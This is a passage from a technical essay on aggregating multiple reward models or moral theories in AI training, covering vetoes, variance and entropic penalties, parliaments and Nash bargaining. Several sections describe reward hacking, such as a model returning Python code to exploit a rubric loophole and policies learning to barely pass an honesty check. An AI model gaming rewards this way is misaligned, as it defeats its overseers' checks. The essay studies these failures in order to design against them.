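
Whether this leads to evasive answers depends on how the members score evasion. C's 3 for the user's wishes is generous, because the user asked for a message and didn't get one. If that score were 1, it would be C's lowest, and B would win with 2. A version of B with an honesty score of 3.5 would also beat C. The minimum favours bland replies when the members score an unhelpful answer as mediocre instead of bad. A developer could correct this by including a member that gives evasions low scores.

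There is little direct evidence that minimums produce bland replies in practice. Coste and colleagues warn that the rule's conservatism can carry a "performance penalty", but they do not mention blandness. The closest parallel comes from training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a particular prompt. A language model usually judges each response against them. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes how a judge may give credit for a criterion even though the response omits the information it asks for. If this happens repeatedly, training can reinforce generic statements, because responses that leave out the specifics are not penalized. The cause there is the judge's error rather than the use of a minimum, but C benefits from similar leniency.

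### Vetoes and absolute prohibitions

Some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever the benefits. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* gives the example of torture, which international law prohibits even when it is the only way to avert a catastrophe. Under the mean rule, a large enough benefit can outweigh any finite penalty, and infinite penalties can leave the sums undefined. A veto avoids both problems by removing the forbidden options before adding up scores.

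In the grandfather example, a developer might reject every response with an honesty score below 0 and average the other two scores for the rest. A fails with an honesty score of −2, and B wins with an average of 5, against 3 for C. B would also beat C, by 4 to 3, if the average included honesty. The developer still has a good reason to leave honesty out, because the meaningless reply with an honesty score of 1000 passes the check and would win if honesty counted toward its average. If honesty serves only as a check, that reply scores 0.

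With best-of-n, the developer can discard the rejected responses, but reinforcement learning needs a score for them. Suppose A gets 0, the three responses start out equally likely and $\tau = 1$. Training to the optimum would give A a probability of 0.6%, B 88% and C 12%. Zero works here only because both permitted responses score above it. A permitted response with a score of −1 would end up less likely than the forbidden one. The check also requires someone to have decided what an honesty score of 0 means.

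The developer must also decide which members get a veto. Van de Poel would rather have decision-makers deliberate about moral reasons than apply a formula. He suggests that, while deliberating, they imagine how a decision might turn out and try to avoid outcomes that are unacceptable on any credible theory, which in effect gives every such theory a veto.

Such a rule can easily exclude every option, as Kira's dinner shows. Each of the three dishes is wrong according to at least two of her four moral views, so if all four had a veto, she could order nothing. If only the absolute rule against pork had one, it would exclude the pie, and she could choose between the linguine and the curry some other way. Van de Poel says that if no outcome is acceptable, the decision-maker may conclude that they should not take the risk, or look for the least unacceptable outcome if they cannot avoid deciding.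 A chatbot can't always avoid the problem by declining to answer, because a refusal is also a response and some member may object to it.

A veto also doesn't depend on credence. The rule against pork would exclude the pie whether Kira had 20% or 2% credence in the rule. Restricting vetoes to "credible" theories helps only if someone decides how much credence is enough.

### Making one reward conditional on another

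Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested a related method in reinforcement learning in *GDPO*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics. The model could earn one point for a correct answer and another for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Keeping responses short is much easier to learn than solving the problems. In a run with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness at first declined.

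Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, an obvious remedy, made little difference to the share of responses over the limit. On AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, the share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Liu and colleagues then made the length reward conditional on a correct answer.

| Response | Total with separate rewards | Total with conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
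| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

Because an answer is either correct or not, the condition works as a full veto, and a wrong answer gets no reward. Liu and colleagues tried this condition with two training methods. GRPO, a common one, adds up the rewards and compares each response's total with those of other responses to the same prompt. Their own method, GDPO, compares responses on each reward separately and then adds the results. The table shows the outcomes on AIME.

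| Training | Length reward | Correct answers | Responses over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Separate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy by 3.1 points with GRPO and 4.6 with GDPO, and in both cases more responses ran over the limit. Training with separate rewards made the model worse at AIME than before training, and only GDPO with the conditional reward made it better.

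The gain in accuracy may not be very robust. This AIME set has 30 problems, so 4.6 points is between one and two problems. On four other benchmarks, the condition changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points with GDPO, and it improved accuracy on none of them with GRPO. The effect on priorities was more consistent. On all five benchmarks and with both methods, the model exceeded the length limit more often once wrong answers were no longer rewarded for brevity. The experiment also had known correct answers, whereas a veto on dishonesty would have to rely on a learned score.

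### Vetoes in rubrics

Vetoes have become common in rubric-based training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) already had "Essential" criteria, covering critical facts and safety checks, whose omission invalidates a response. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built such a category into the reward for a model that answers questions about images. Their system takes a weighted sum over all the criteria, then sets the reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly satisfies two. They argue that without this step, good work on additional criteria could make up for a failure on an essential one. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which also deals with questions about images, cancels the credit for both the answer and the rubric if the response makes a listed error.

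Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, compared a veto with averaging. When their system detects the model exploiting a loophole in the rubric, it can add a criterion that forbids the trick. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, the rubric required only "a script", and the model returned Python code. They trained one version in which breaking an added criterion reduced the reward to zero, and another in which the added criteria entered a weighted average with the rest. Both versions started from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the veto version scored higher on all three benchmarks: 5.3 against 3.4 on Arena-Hard, 82.9 against 80.8 on InfoBench, and 2.91 against 2.80 on FollowBench.

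A veto also makes mistakes more harmful, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their system normally detects loopholes by comparing the model's response with a good reference answer, and human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of its decisions. Without the reference answer, agreement fell to 67.1%. The model trained on those less reliable decisions scored 77.4 on InfoBench, compared with 81.2 when trained with an ordinary rubric and no added criteria. It also did slightly worse on FollowBench, though better on Arena-Hard.

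Other systems limit a veto to one part of the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups medical criteria into dimensions and gives each a "failure clause", for example that the response must not delay urgent care. A response that breaks the clause gets no credit for that dimension. *RUBAS* (2026), which concerns the safety of AI agents, gives a dimension a penalty score if the agent breaks one of its strict rules. Both systems then add or average the dimension scores, so good scores elsewhere can compensate for a violation. With three equally weighted dimensions, a penalty of −1 on one and full marks of 1 on the others would average 0.33. Allowing this compensation may be reasonable for a minor rule, but it is incompatible with an absolute prohibition.

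### What a threshold adds to a score

A theory's scores may not determine what it permits. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd describe a runaway trolley that will kill five strangers unless you put your legs in its path. On Peter Singer's utilitarian view, you must do it. Daniel Muñoz holds that it would be admirable, but that you may refuse because you have a right over your own body.

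Kaczmarek and Lloyd represent the disagreement by giving each option two numbers. Its requiring strength measures how strongly your reasons count towards making it a duty, and its justifying strength measures how strongly they count towards making it permissible. An option is permissible if its justifying strength is at least as great as the requiring strength of every alternative.

| Option | Requiring strength (both views) | Justifying strength (Singer) | Justifying strength (Muñoz) |
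|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Rescue the five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Refusing is wrong on Singer's view, because 0.5 is less than 5, and permissible on Muñoz's, because 10 is more than 5. The two views agree on the requiring strengths, so a reward model that learned only those would not capture the disagreement. A threshold can mark which options are allowed, and the scores can then rank those options.

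A fixed threshold fits absolute prohibitions better than ordinary permissions. If eleven people were on the track, rescuing them would have a requiring strength of 11, and refusing would be wrong even on Muñoz's view, although the refusal would be the same act. A developer who rejects every response with an honesty score below 0 ignores the alternatives. This suits the theory that deception is always wrong, but not the theory that it is wrong only when an honest answer would serve nearly as well.

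For some theories, it is unclear where the threshold belongs. Van de Poel notes that deontological theories naturally divide acts into permissible and impermissible ones, but that this division is somewhat artificial for utilitarianism. In one version of his lockdown example, utilitarianism permits both no lockdown and a partial lockdown, so no lockdown and a full lockdown tie as the options most likely to be permissible, at 50% each. If utilitarianism permitted only its best option, the partial lockdown, the probability that no lockdown is permissible would drop to 20%, and the full lockdown alone would be most likely to be permissible.

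Sharp cut-offs can also make the outcome depend on accidents, such as how other responses in the group scored. Before applying their veto, Yu and colleagues rescale the scores on each criterion across the responses to the same prompt, so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose that the pass mark is 0.5 and three responses have raw scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 1 on an essential criterion. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.33 and 1, so the second response fails and loses its whole reward. If the first response had scored 0.2 instead, the second would have received 0.5, which counts as partly satisfying the criterion.

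A softer rule measures how far each option falls short of being permissible and minimises the expected shortfall. Kaczmarek and Lloyd reject this rule because it can sacrifice a great deal to avoid a small wrong. In their example, one theory permits both of two options but gives the first a requiring strength of 20 and the second 0. An equally credible theory requires the second option, giving it a strength of 11 and the first 10. The first option has an expected shortfall of 0.5 and the second has none, so the rule picks the second, even though the first has a higher average requiring strength (15 against 5.5). An outright veto on impermissible options would also pick the second.

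A policy can also learn to write responses that barely pass the check. A message with scores of 9 for comfort, 8 for the user's wishes and 0.1 for honesty would pass and easily beat B. Errors in the honesty score make this worse. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and independent across responses. A message with a true honesty score of −0.5 then has a 31% chance of passing. If a developer draws 16 such messages, the chance that at least one passes is 99.7%.

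## The case for a middle course: penalising disagreement

A developer can also keep the average but subtract a variance penalty, which lowers a response's score when the members disagree about it. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily disagreement counts. In the grandfather example, A's penalised score is $5 - 24.67\lambda$ and B's is $4 - 2.67\lambda$. C always scores 3, because the members agree about it. A, the deceptive message, therefore wins when $\lambda$ is below about 0.045. B, which omits the diagnosis, wins from there up to 0.375, and C, the general advice, wins above that. Since the winner depends on $\lambda$, a developer needs a reason for penalising disagreement at all, and then a reason for a particular $\lambda$.

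### Aversion to moral risk

An option that all the theories rate fairly well often has the highest average score. LSE's *What ought to be our response to moral uncertainty* (2023) describes a choice between three options under two equally credible theories. One option scores 100 and 0, another 0 and 100, and a compromise scores 80 on both. The compromise has the highest average, so choosing it requires no dislike of disagreement. If it scored only 45 on both, the other two options would have the higher average, at 50. Someone who still chose the compromise would be averse to moral risk, meaning they would give up some expected choiceworthiness to avoid depending on which theory is right.

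*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) examines this attitude in a rule that multiplies the theories' gains instead of adding them. In its example, two theories are equally credible and two states of the world are equally likely. Act $a$ is worth 2 in one state and 1 in the other, but the theories disagree about which state is better. Act $b$ is worth 2 in both states on the first theory and 1 in both on the second. Both acts have an expected choiceworthiness of 1.5. However, the expected value of $a$ is 1.5 on each theory, while that of $b$ is 2 on the first and 1 on the second. The credence-weighted product is therefore 1.5 for $a$ and about 1.41 for $b$, so the rule favours $a$, the morally safer act.

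They doubt this is a good reason to favour it. In another of their examples, James has a fixed budget for charity and cannot decide between a project that fights poverty and one that helps animals. Many people in his position are strongly inclined to split the money. If the good done is proportional to the money spent, expected choiceworthiness never ranks a split above giving everything to the better project, whereas the multiplying rule can. But if James is evenly torn, the multiplying rule also makes him indifferent between splitting the budget evenly and tossing a coin to decide which project gets all of it, since each theory assigns both options the same expected value. People who want to split the money would rarely be just as happy with the coin toss. The objection has less force against a penalty on individual responses, because either result of the toss would be a contested response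 and lose points, while the split would not.

The familiar argument that repetition makes risk aversion wasteful gives little support to neutrality about moral risk. If a chatbot takes the same gamble in 10,000 conversations, and the results are independent, its average result will be very close to the expected one, so giving up expected value to avoid the risk each time would be a waste. This works for many doubts about facts, but moral doubts don't cancel out in the same way. If deceiving a patient is gravely wrong, it is gravely wrong in all 10,000 conversations. The argument's failure here doesn't show how much aversion would be right.

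### Disputes between theories and doubts about facts

A response can be risky because theories disagree about it or because its outcome is uncertain. *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty* (Dietrich, 2019) illustrates the difference with two options. The first has a certain outcome, worth 4 on one theory and 0 on the other. The second is an even gamble between two outcomes, one worth 4 on both theories and the other worth 0 on both. Both theories are risk-averse, so the gamble is worth 1 on each, rather than its expected value of 2.

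| Option | First theory | Second theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Mean minus 0.25 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain outcome, disputed value | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Even gamble, agreed values | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Expected choiceworthiness includes a discount for factual risk, because the theories' valuations already include one, but it has no discount for moral risk. A variance penalty adds one, and with $\lambda = 0.25$ the two options have equal scores.

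The penalty does not respond to factual doubt within a single theory. Suppose nobody knows whether the grandfather will learn his diagnosis anyway. If he doesn't, B deserves a 10 for comfort. If he does, he will feel betrayed by the omission, and B deserves a 2. At even odds its comfort score is still 6, and the members disagree exactly as much as before. The full variance has two parts:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within each member} + \text{disagreement between members}$$

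The comfort score now has a variance of 16 from doubt about the facts, and the other two scores have none, so the first part is 5.33. Disagreement adds 2.67, for a total of 8. With $\lambda = 0.25$, a penalty on disagreement alone leaves B at 3.33, and B wins. A penalty on the total leaves it at 2, and C wins. (Some philosophers also use a variance to put theories on a common scale, but they measure how one theory's scores vary across options, which is a different quantity.)

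There is a case for paying attention to the first part as well. Suppose an act is impermissible if its choiceworthiness falls below 0. One response has an expected value of 5 and, because of doubts about the facts, a standard deviation of 4, while another has an expected value of 4 and a standard deviation of 1. If the values follow a bell curve, the first has an 11% chance of being impermissible and the second less than one in 10,000, even though the first has the higher expected choiceworthiness. The danger is greater when similar theories depend on the same facts. If two equally weighted theories each give the first response a standard deviation of 4 and their values vary independently, the standard deviation of the average is 2.8 and the chance falls to about 4%, but it stays at 11% if their values rise and fall together.

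A penalty on disagreement gives no protection here, since both members may score the first response at 5. A developer would need to know each member's range of possible values. Even then, variance is a crude measure of danger, because it counts unexpectedly good outcomes as well as disasters. If a theory already discounts a gamble for its risk, as both theories do in Dietrich's example, a penalty on total variance discounts the same risk twice.

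### An adversary who must pay

Hahami and colleagues derive a smoother alternative to the variance penalty by imagining an adversary who wants a response to look bad. The adversary can move weight from members with high scores to members with low ones, but must pay for every departure from the original weights. Let $p_i$ be the original weight on member $i$, $q_i$ the adversary's weight and $r_i$ the score. The price is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two sets of weights, and the response receives the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

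$$\tilde r = \min_q \left[\sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i}\right]$$

To find the minimum, define

$$Z = \sum_i p_i e^{-r_i/\beta}, \qquad q_i^* = \frac{p_i e^{-r_i/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The weights $q_i^*$ sum to 1 and favour members with low scores. Rearranging their definition gives $r_i = -\beta \log Z - \beta \log (q_i^*/p_i)$. With this in place of $r_i$, the expression in the brackets becomes

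$$-\beta \log Z + \beta \sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{q_i^*}.$$

The sum is another KL divergence, so it cannot be negative, and it is zero only when the adversary chooses $q_i = q_i^*$. That leaves

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \sum_i p_i e^{-r_i/\beta}.$$

This is the entropic rule, named after a measure of risk in finance. For response A with $\beta = 4$, the adversary puts 87% of the weight on honesty, 7% on the user's wishes and 6% on comfort. This lowers the average from 5 to −0.67. Adding the adversary's penalty of 2.52 for changing the weights gives A a score of 1.85.

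When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for moving weight is so high that the adversary doesn't move any, and the rule becomes the mean. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the penalty vanishes, so the adversary moves all the weight to the lowest score and the rule becomes the worst-case rule.

The variance penalty appears when the scores follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ is then $e^{-\mu/\beta + \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}$. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by $-\beta$ gives

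$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. For other distributions there are further terms, beginning with the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by $6\beta^2$. The variance penalty leaves these out, which matters little when $\beta$ is large and a great deal when it is small.

| $\beta$ | A, entropic | B, entropic | A, variance penalty | B, variance penalty | C, both rules |
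|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | **4.35** | 3.93 | **4.38** | 3.93 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.85 | **3.67** | 1.92 | **3.67** | 3 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 2.96 | −7.33 | 2.67 | **3** |

The entropic rule's choice changes from A to B at a $\beta$ of about 11.8 and from B to C at about 1.07. Both rules pick the same winner in each row, but at $\beta = 1$ the variance penalty gives A a score of −7.33, although no member scored it below −2. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the members' actual scores could justify a result below the lowest score.

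### The optimistic version

The same paper also derives a rule in which uncertainty raises a response's score. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ now stands for the penalty for drifting from that model. A developer who is unsure of $r$ can average this multiplier over the possible values of $r$. Suppose $r$ is equally likely to be 0 or 4, and $\beta = 1$. The multipliers are 1 and 54.6, and their average is 27.8, which is the multiplier for a known score of 3.3, well above the plain average score of 2. Large scores dominate the average because the exponential grows so fast.

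In general, the optimistic score is $\beta \log \sum_i p_i e^{r_i/\beta}$. With $\beta = 4$, A scores 7.05, B 4.33 and C 3, so A's lead over B grows from 1 point to 2.7. The meaningless reply, which a faulty honesty model scored at 1000 and the other models scored at 0, would get about 996.

Hahami and colleagues describe this as the Bayesian answer for a developer with no concern about robustness, and they recommend the pessimistic version against reward hacking. The optimistic version amounts to seeking moral risk, because a policy trained on it would favour responses that score extremely well under some theory, however they score under the others. The mathematics supports both versions equally well, so choosing the cautious one needs a separate justification.

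### Praise that lowers the total

The variance penalty has a flaw that the entropic rule avoids. If three members each score a response at 3, its penalised score is 3. If one of them raises its score to 9, the mean rises to 5 but the variance rises to 8, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalised score falls to 1 (or to −1 if the variance is computed by dividing by $k-1$). The rule ranks the response lower even though one member scores it higher and none scores it lower, which violates the Pareto condition.

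Economists know the problem from investment, where the same formula trades expected return against risk. *Strictly monotone mean-variance preferences with applications to portfolio selection* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeats a standard example with four equally likely states. An investor who maximises the mean minus the variance prefers payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 5. Similarly, raising a reward model's score lowers the ensemble's total once that score is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean, which is one point when $\lambda = 0.5$. If two members score 3 and the third member's score rises from 3, the total climbs to 3.25 when that score reaches 4.5, then declines, and drops below 3 once the score passes 6.

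Wang, Chen and colleagues show that the variance penalty also corresponds to an adversary, which helps to explain the failure. This adversary may use negative weights, and a quadratic term is added to the weighted sum of the scores. For scores of 3, 3 and 9 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the adversary chooses weights of 1, 1 and −1. The weighted sum is −3 and the quadratic term is 4, so the total is 1. Because the third weight is negative, a higher score from that member lowers the total. The entropic adversary's weights are always positive, so a higher score never lowers the total. With $\beta = 1$, the same scores give about 3.4, against 3 for the unanimous response.

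*Monotonic mean-deviation risk measures* (2023) notes that replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation, does not always solve the problem. With $k$ equally weighted members, that penalty satisfies the Pareto condition only if $\lambda$ is at most $1/\sqrt{k-1}$, which is 0.71 for three members and 0.20 for 25.

*Dynamically optimal portfolios for monotone mean–variance preferences* (Černý, Ruf and Schweizer, 2025) gives a more direct repair, which allows part of any payoff to be discarded before the penalty is applied, in whatever way makes the result highest. For scores of 3, 3 and 9 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the best choice is to count the 9 as 4.5, which gives 3.25. A higher score no longer lowers the total, but raising the third score above 4.5 doesn't increase it either, so a response with scores of 3, 3 and 5 ties with one that scores 3, 3 and 9. Wang, Chen and colleagues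 break such ties by setting a small positive minimum for each of the adversary's weights.

How serious the flaw is depends on what the members are meant to measure. Coste and colleagues used the penalty to stop a policy from exploiting one faulty reward model that overrates bad responses. If all three models are meant to measure the same quality, a developer might reasonably distrust a lone 9 beside two 3s. If the 9 instead means that the message is very kind, and the 3s are for two other considerations that the kindness doesn't affect, the disagreement is no reason to mark the message down.

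Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula as the default for small ensembles, because with five members even the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%, and the further terms are harder still to estimate. This makes sense if the members are a sample from a larger population of possible reward models, such as those produced by different random seeds. But a developer who combines scores for comfort, the user's wishes and honesty isn't sampling from a population. All three scores are known, so the developer can use the full entropic formula, which takes one more line of code.

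### What the two rules reward

Under the variance penalty, a policy can raise its total by becoming worse at something. With $\lambda = 0.25$, lowering A's comfort score from 9 to 8 would raise its total from −1.17 to −0.89. B's comfort score of 6 is exactly at the limit above which more comfort lowers the total. A version of B that was slightly more comforting but otherwise the same, with scores of 7, 4 and 2, would get 3.28 instead of 3.33, so the training signal would favour the less comforting message.

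The entropic rule rewards a policy for improving any of a response's scores, but most for improving the lowest. The worst-case rule rewards only improvements to the lowest score. Under the entropic rule, the adversary's weights determine how much each improvement counts. For B with $\beta = 4$ they are 0.51 on honesty, 0.31 on the user's wishes and 0.19 on comfort, so a small gain in honesty is worth almost three times as much as an equal gain in comfort. As the honesty score rises towards the others, the weights become more equal.

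The rule limits the effect of extreme praise but not of extreme criticism. With three equally weighted members, one member's praise can raise a response's score by at most $0.41\beta$ if the other two score it equally. At $\beta = 4$, the meaningless reply gets 1.6, despite its 1000 for honesty. When the honesty model had a weight of only 0.01, it had to score A below about −345 to make A lose to B under the mean. Under the entropic rule with $\beta = 4$, it only has to score A below about −11.5. Aversion to moral risk therefore prevents fanaticism about enormous benefits but worsens fanaticism about catastrophes.

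A cap on the influence of praise also has a drawback. The entropic rule ranks responses by the expected value of $-e^{-r/\beta}$, a function that levels off as scores rise. Baker objects to levelling off in general, using a case with two theories. The first theory has 49% credence and scores one option at 100,000 and another at 0. The second has 51% credence and scores the first option at 0 and the second at 10,000. The first option seems clearly better, since the credences are almost equal and ten times as much is at stake under the first theory. But a function that has levelled off hardly distinguishes 100,000 from 10,000, so the slightly higher credence favours the second option. The entropic rule with $\beta = 1$ also picks the second option, by 0.71 to 0.67.

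The entropic rule has the same problem with mixtures as the worst-case rule. At $\beta = 1$, it gives about 0.7 to the response with scores of 10 and 0, about 0.7 to the one with scores of 0 and 10, and 4 to the one with scores of 4 and 4. A developer using the rule would again choose the third response over a coin toss between the first two, even though the coin toss has a higher expected score, 5, under both members.

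Baker also discusses a rule from the philosopher Lara Buchak that adjusts the probabilities instead of the scores. One version starts from the lowest score and adds each further gain, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. With three equally weighted members, A gets 2.56, B gets 3.11 and C gets 3, so B wins. A response with scores of 3, 3 and 9 gets 3.67, in line with the Pareto condition. Baker objects that the rule does not prevent fanaticism, because it shrinks the influence of an improbable theory without removing it, and large enough stakes can outweigh that reduction.

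### Choosing how much disagreement should cost

Developers usually choose $\lambda$ by trial. Coste and colleagues report best-of-n results for $\lambda = 0.5$ because it performed best, though they found that many other values also worked well. The reward models they combined differed only by random seed, so the best value reflects how unreliable those models were. A penalty may usefully guard against errors that optimisation exploits, but that would not show how averse to moral risk an AI model should be.

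Hahami and colleagues suggest a default that needs no tuning, which is to set $\beta$ equal to $\tau$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. This makes $\lambda = 1/(2\tau)$. They acknowledge that $\beta$ and $\tau$ serve different purposes and that they link them for simplicity. As a moral choice, the link would be arbitrary. The disagreement penalty leads to B when $\tau = 4$ and to C when $\tau = 1$, so a setting meant to keep the text close to the starting model would determine whether the user gets a message or general advice.

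A moral justification could come from the theories themselves. In *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, Dietrich and Jabarian (2018) give a qualified defence of a rule that treats moral risk as the credible theories treat risk in general. They argue that this respects a person's own beliefs about risk, whereas other rules impose an attitude to risk ad hoc. In the example with the even gamble, both theories valued an even chance of 4 or 0 at 1. Someone certain that this attitude is right could set $\lambda$ to 0.25 or $\beta$ to about 1.64, and either setting would pick B for the grandfather. Someone certain of a risk-neutral theory would set $\lambda$ to 0 and pick A.

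Most people are certain of neither. Baker argues that anyone who takes moral uncertainty seriously should also be unsure how much aversion to moral risk is appropriate, if any. Averaging over the possible attitudes to risk may not help. When the stakes are enormous according to one theory, the option that theory favours gets an enormous score under the risk-neutral rule, but its score barely changes under a rule that levels off. The neutral rule would then dominate the average, making the average fanatical too. *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) rejects a family of rules for moral uncertainty on the ground that comparisons of value between theories are meaningless. If that is right, the size of a disagreement is also meaningless, and no value of $\lambda$ could be justified.

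If such comparisons do make sense, $\beta$ has a meaning that people could debate without mathematics. Under the entropic rule, a response can never score more than $\beta \log(1/p)$ above the score from a member with weight $p$, however high the other members' scores are. With three equally weighted members, the limit is about $1.1\beta$. So $\beta$ limits how far high scores can make up for one very low score. Suppose a developer decides that no amount of comfort or obedience could make a message with an honesty score of −2 better than general advice that scores 3 on everything. The other merits must then add less than 5 points, which requires a $\beta$ below about 4.55.

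## The case for compromise: parliaments, bargaining and votes

The mean, the worst-case rule and the penalties for disagreement all require comparing one theory's numbers with another's. Philosophers who distrust such comparisons have looked instead to voting and bargaining, which people with different values use to settle disputes. In the grandfather example, the obvious compromise is B, the message that leaves out the diagnosis but says nothing false, because all three members rank it second. Whether voting or bargaining leads to B depends heavily on the rules.

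### A parliament of moral theories

Nick Bostrom proposed a parliament of moral theories in a blog post, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?* (2009). Each theory sends delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Bostrom's example is someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates could give way on most issues in return for winning on the one they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to research on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) and otherwise live selfishly.

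Under ordinary majority voting, the egoists would have no reason to make that concession. Bostrom therefore adds a trick, which Newberry and Ord develop. The delegates believe that each vote will be settled by proportional chances voting, a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small party then seems to have some chance of winning, so a majority has a reason to offer it something. The parliament never actually holds the lottery and instead chooses the option with the most votes, so an option with very little support cannot win by luck.

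Before voting, delegates can trade their votes on one issue for votes on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Newberry and Ord apply this to Kira's dinner, with 100 delegates divided among her four moral views. If each delegate voted for a dish that their own view permits, the pork pie would get 40 votes and the lentil curry 30 at most. Newberry and Ord still expect the curry to win, because nobody would strongly oppose it, while three of the four groups would strongly oppose the pie and one would strongly oppose the linguine. They acknowledge that this is a guess about how the talks would go, since the example leaves out how strongly each group objects.

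They also argue that a parliament can find compromises that averaging misses. For example, one option might score 100 on the first theory and 0 on the second, another 0 and 100, and a compromise 45 on both. Averaging never picks the compromise, whatever the credences and however one rescales the theories, but a parliament could. However, if the delegates could agree on a lottery, they would prefer a coin toss between the other two options, which has an expected score of 50 on each theory.

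Newberry and Ord describe the older rules as parliaments without negotiation. Under My Favourite Theory, the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is approval voting, in which delegates may vote for several options. Expected choiceworthiness is range voting, in which every delegate scores each option and the one with the highest total wins.

Their main objection to their own proposal is that a parliament's choices can be circular. Suppose three equally credible theories rank three options as X, Y, Z; as Y, Z, X; and as Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. A developer who used such votes to label pairs of responses would get labels that no reward model could fit, since a reward model gives each response a single score. Considering all the options together removes the circularity, but the more decisions a parliament settles at once, the harder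 its decisions are to work out.

### Drawing one member at random

The simplest lottery rule draws one member at random, with probability equal to its weight, and uses the response that member ranks highest. Voting theorists call this random dictator. In the grandfather example, it selects A, the deceptive message, two times in three and C, the general advice, one time in three. It never selects B, because no member ranks B first.

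A developer might try to imitate this by drawing a new member at each training step and using its score as the reward. On average, however, this has the same effect as the mean rule. If $\pi(y)$ is the policy's probability of response $y$, each step moves the policy along the gradient of its average score, and averaging over the draw gives

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) R_i(y) \;=\; \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) R_{\text{mean}}(y).$$

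The draw only adds noise, so with small enough steps the policy would end up in the same place.

To keep the lottery, the developer has to draw the member when choosing a response. With best-of-n, the developer could draw a member for each conversation and select the response it scores highest. The developer could also train a separate policy for each member and draw one policy per conversation. With $\tau = 1$, responses A, B and C would then have probabilities of 64%, 11% and 25%, compared with 67%, 24% and 9% under the mean rule. This mixture is the ordinary average of the three policies, whereas the policy trained on the mean score is their geometric average, rescaled to sum to 1. B is more likely under the geometric average because that average favours responses that are reasonably likely under every policy.

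Ecoffet and Lehman object to any rule that leaves the final choice to chance. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours an action that every other theory considers terrible, such as shutting down the internet for good. If an agent draws a theory at each of 1,000 steps, it has a 63% chance of taking the action at least once. Drawing once, before deployment, would reduce the risk for a single agent, but many teams may deploy agents, and each team has to draw again whenever it revises its credences. Leaving the choice to chance could also select the meaningless reply that a faulty honesty model scores at 1000. With three equally weighted members, best-of-n with a random draw would select that reply a third of the time whenever it was among the samples.

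### The Nash bargaining solution

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt set voting aside and treat moral uncertainty purely as a bargaining problem. The standard solution, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' gains. In the version that allows for unequal credences, the chosen option is the one that maximises

$$\prod_i \left(R_i - d_i\right)^{w_i}$$

where $R_i$ is the score from theory or member $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $d_i$ is the score it would get if the talks failed. These scores $d_i$ are together called the disagreement point. An option is acceptable only if it gives nobody less than that.

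This formula doesn't require a common scale. Adding 10 to all of one member's scores also adds 10 to its $d_i$, so the gains stay the same. Doubling its scores multiplies every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. The result also doesn't change if a developer splits one member's weight between two exact copies of it.

In one of their examples, the first of three options scores 1 on one theory and 0 on the other, the second scores 0.7 on both, and the third scores 0 and 1. With the lowest scores as the disagreement point, the bargaining solution is the second option whenever each theory has at least 30% credence. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness gives the same result. If the first theory's scores are multiplied by 10, the bargaining solution doesn't change. But at even credences, maximizing expected choiceworthiness now selects the first option, which averages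 5 to the second's 3.85.

In the grandfather example, we can use each member's lowest score among A, B and C as its disagreement point, which is 3 for comfort, 3 for the user's wishes and −2 for honesty. The weights are equal, so the unweighted product gives the right ranking.

| Response | Gain in comfort | Gain in user's wishes | Gain in honesty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hides the diagnosis | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
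| B: omits it, says nothing false | 3 | 1 | 4 | **12** |
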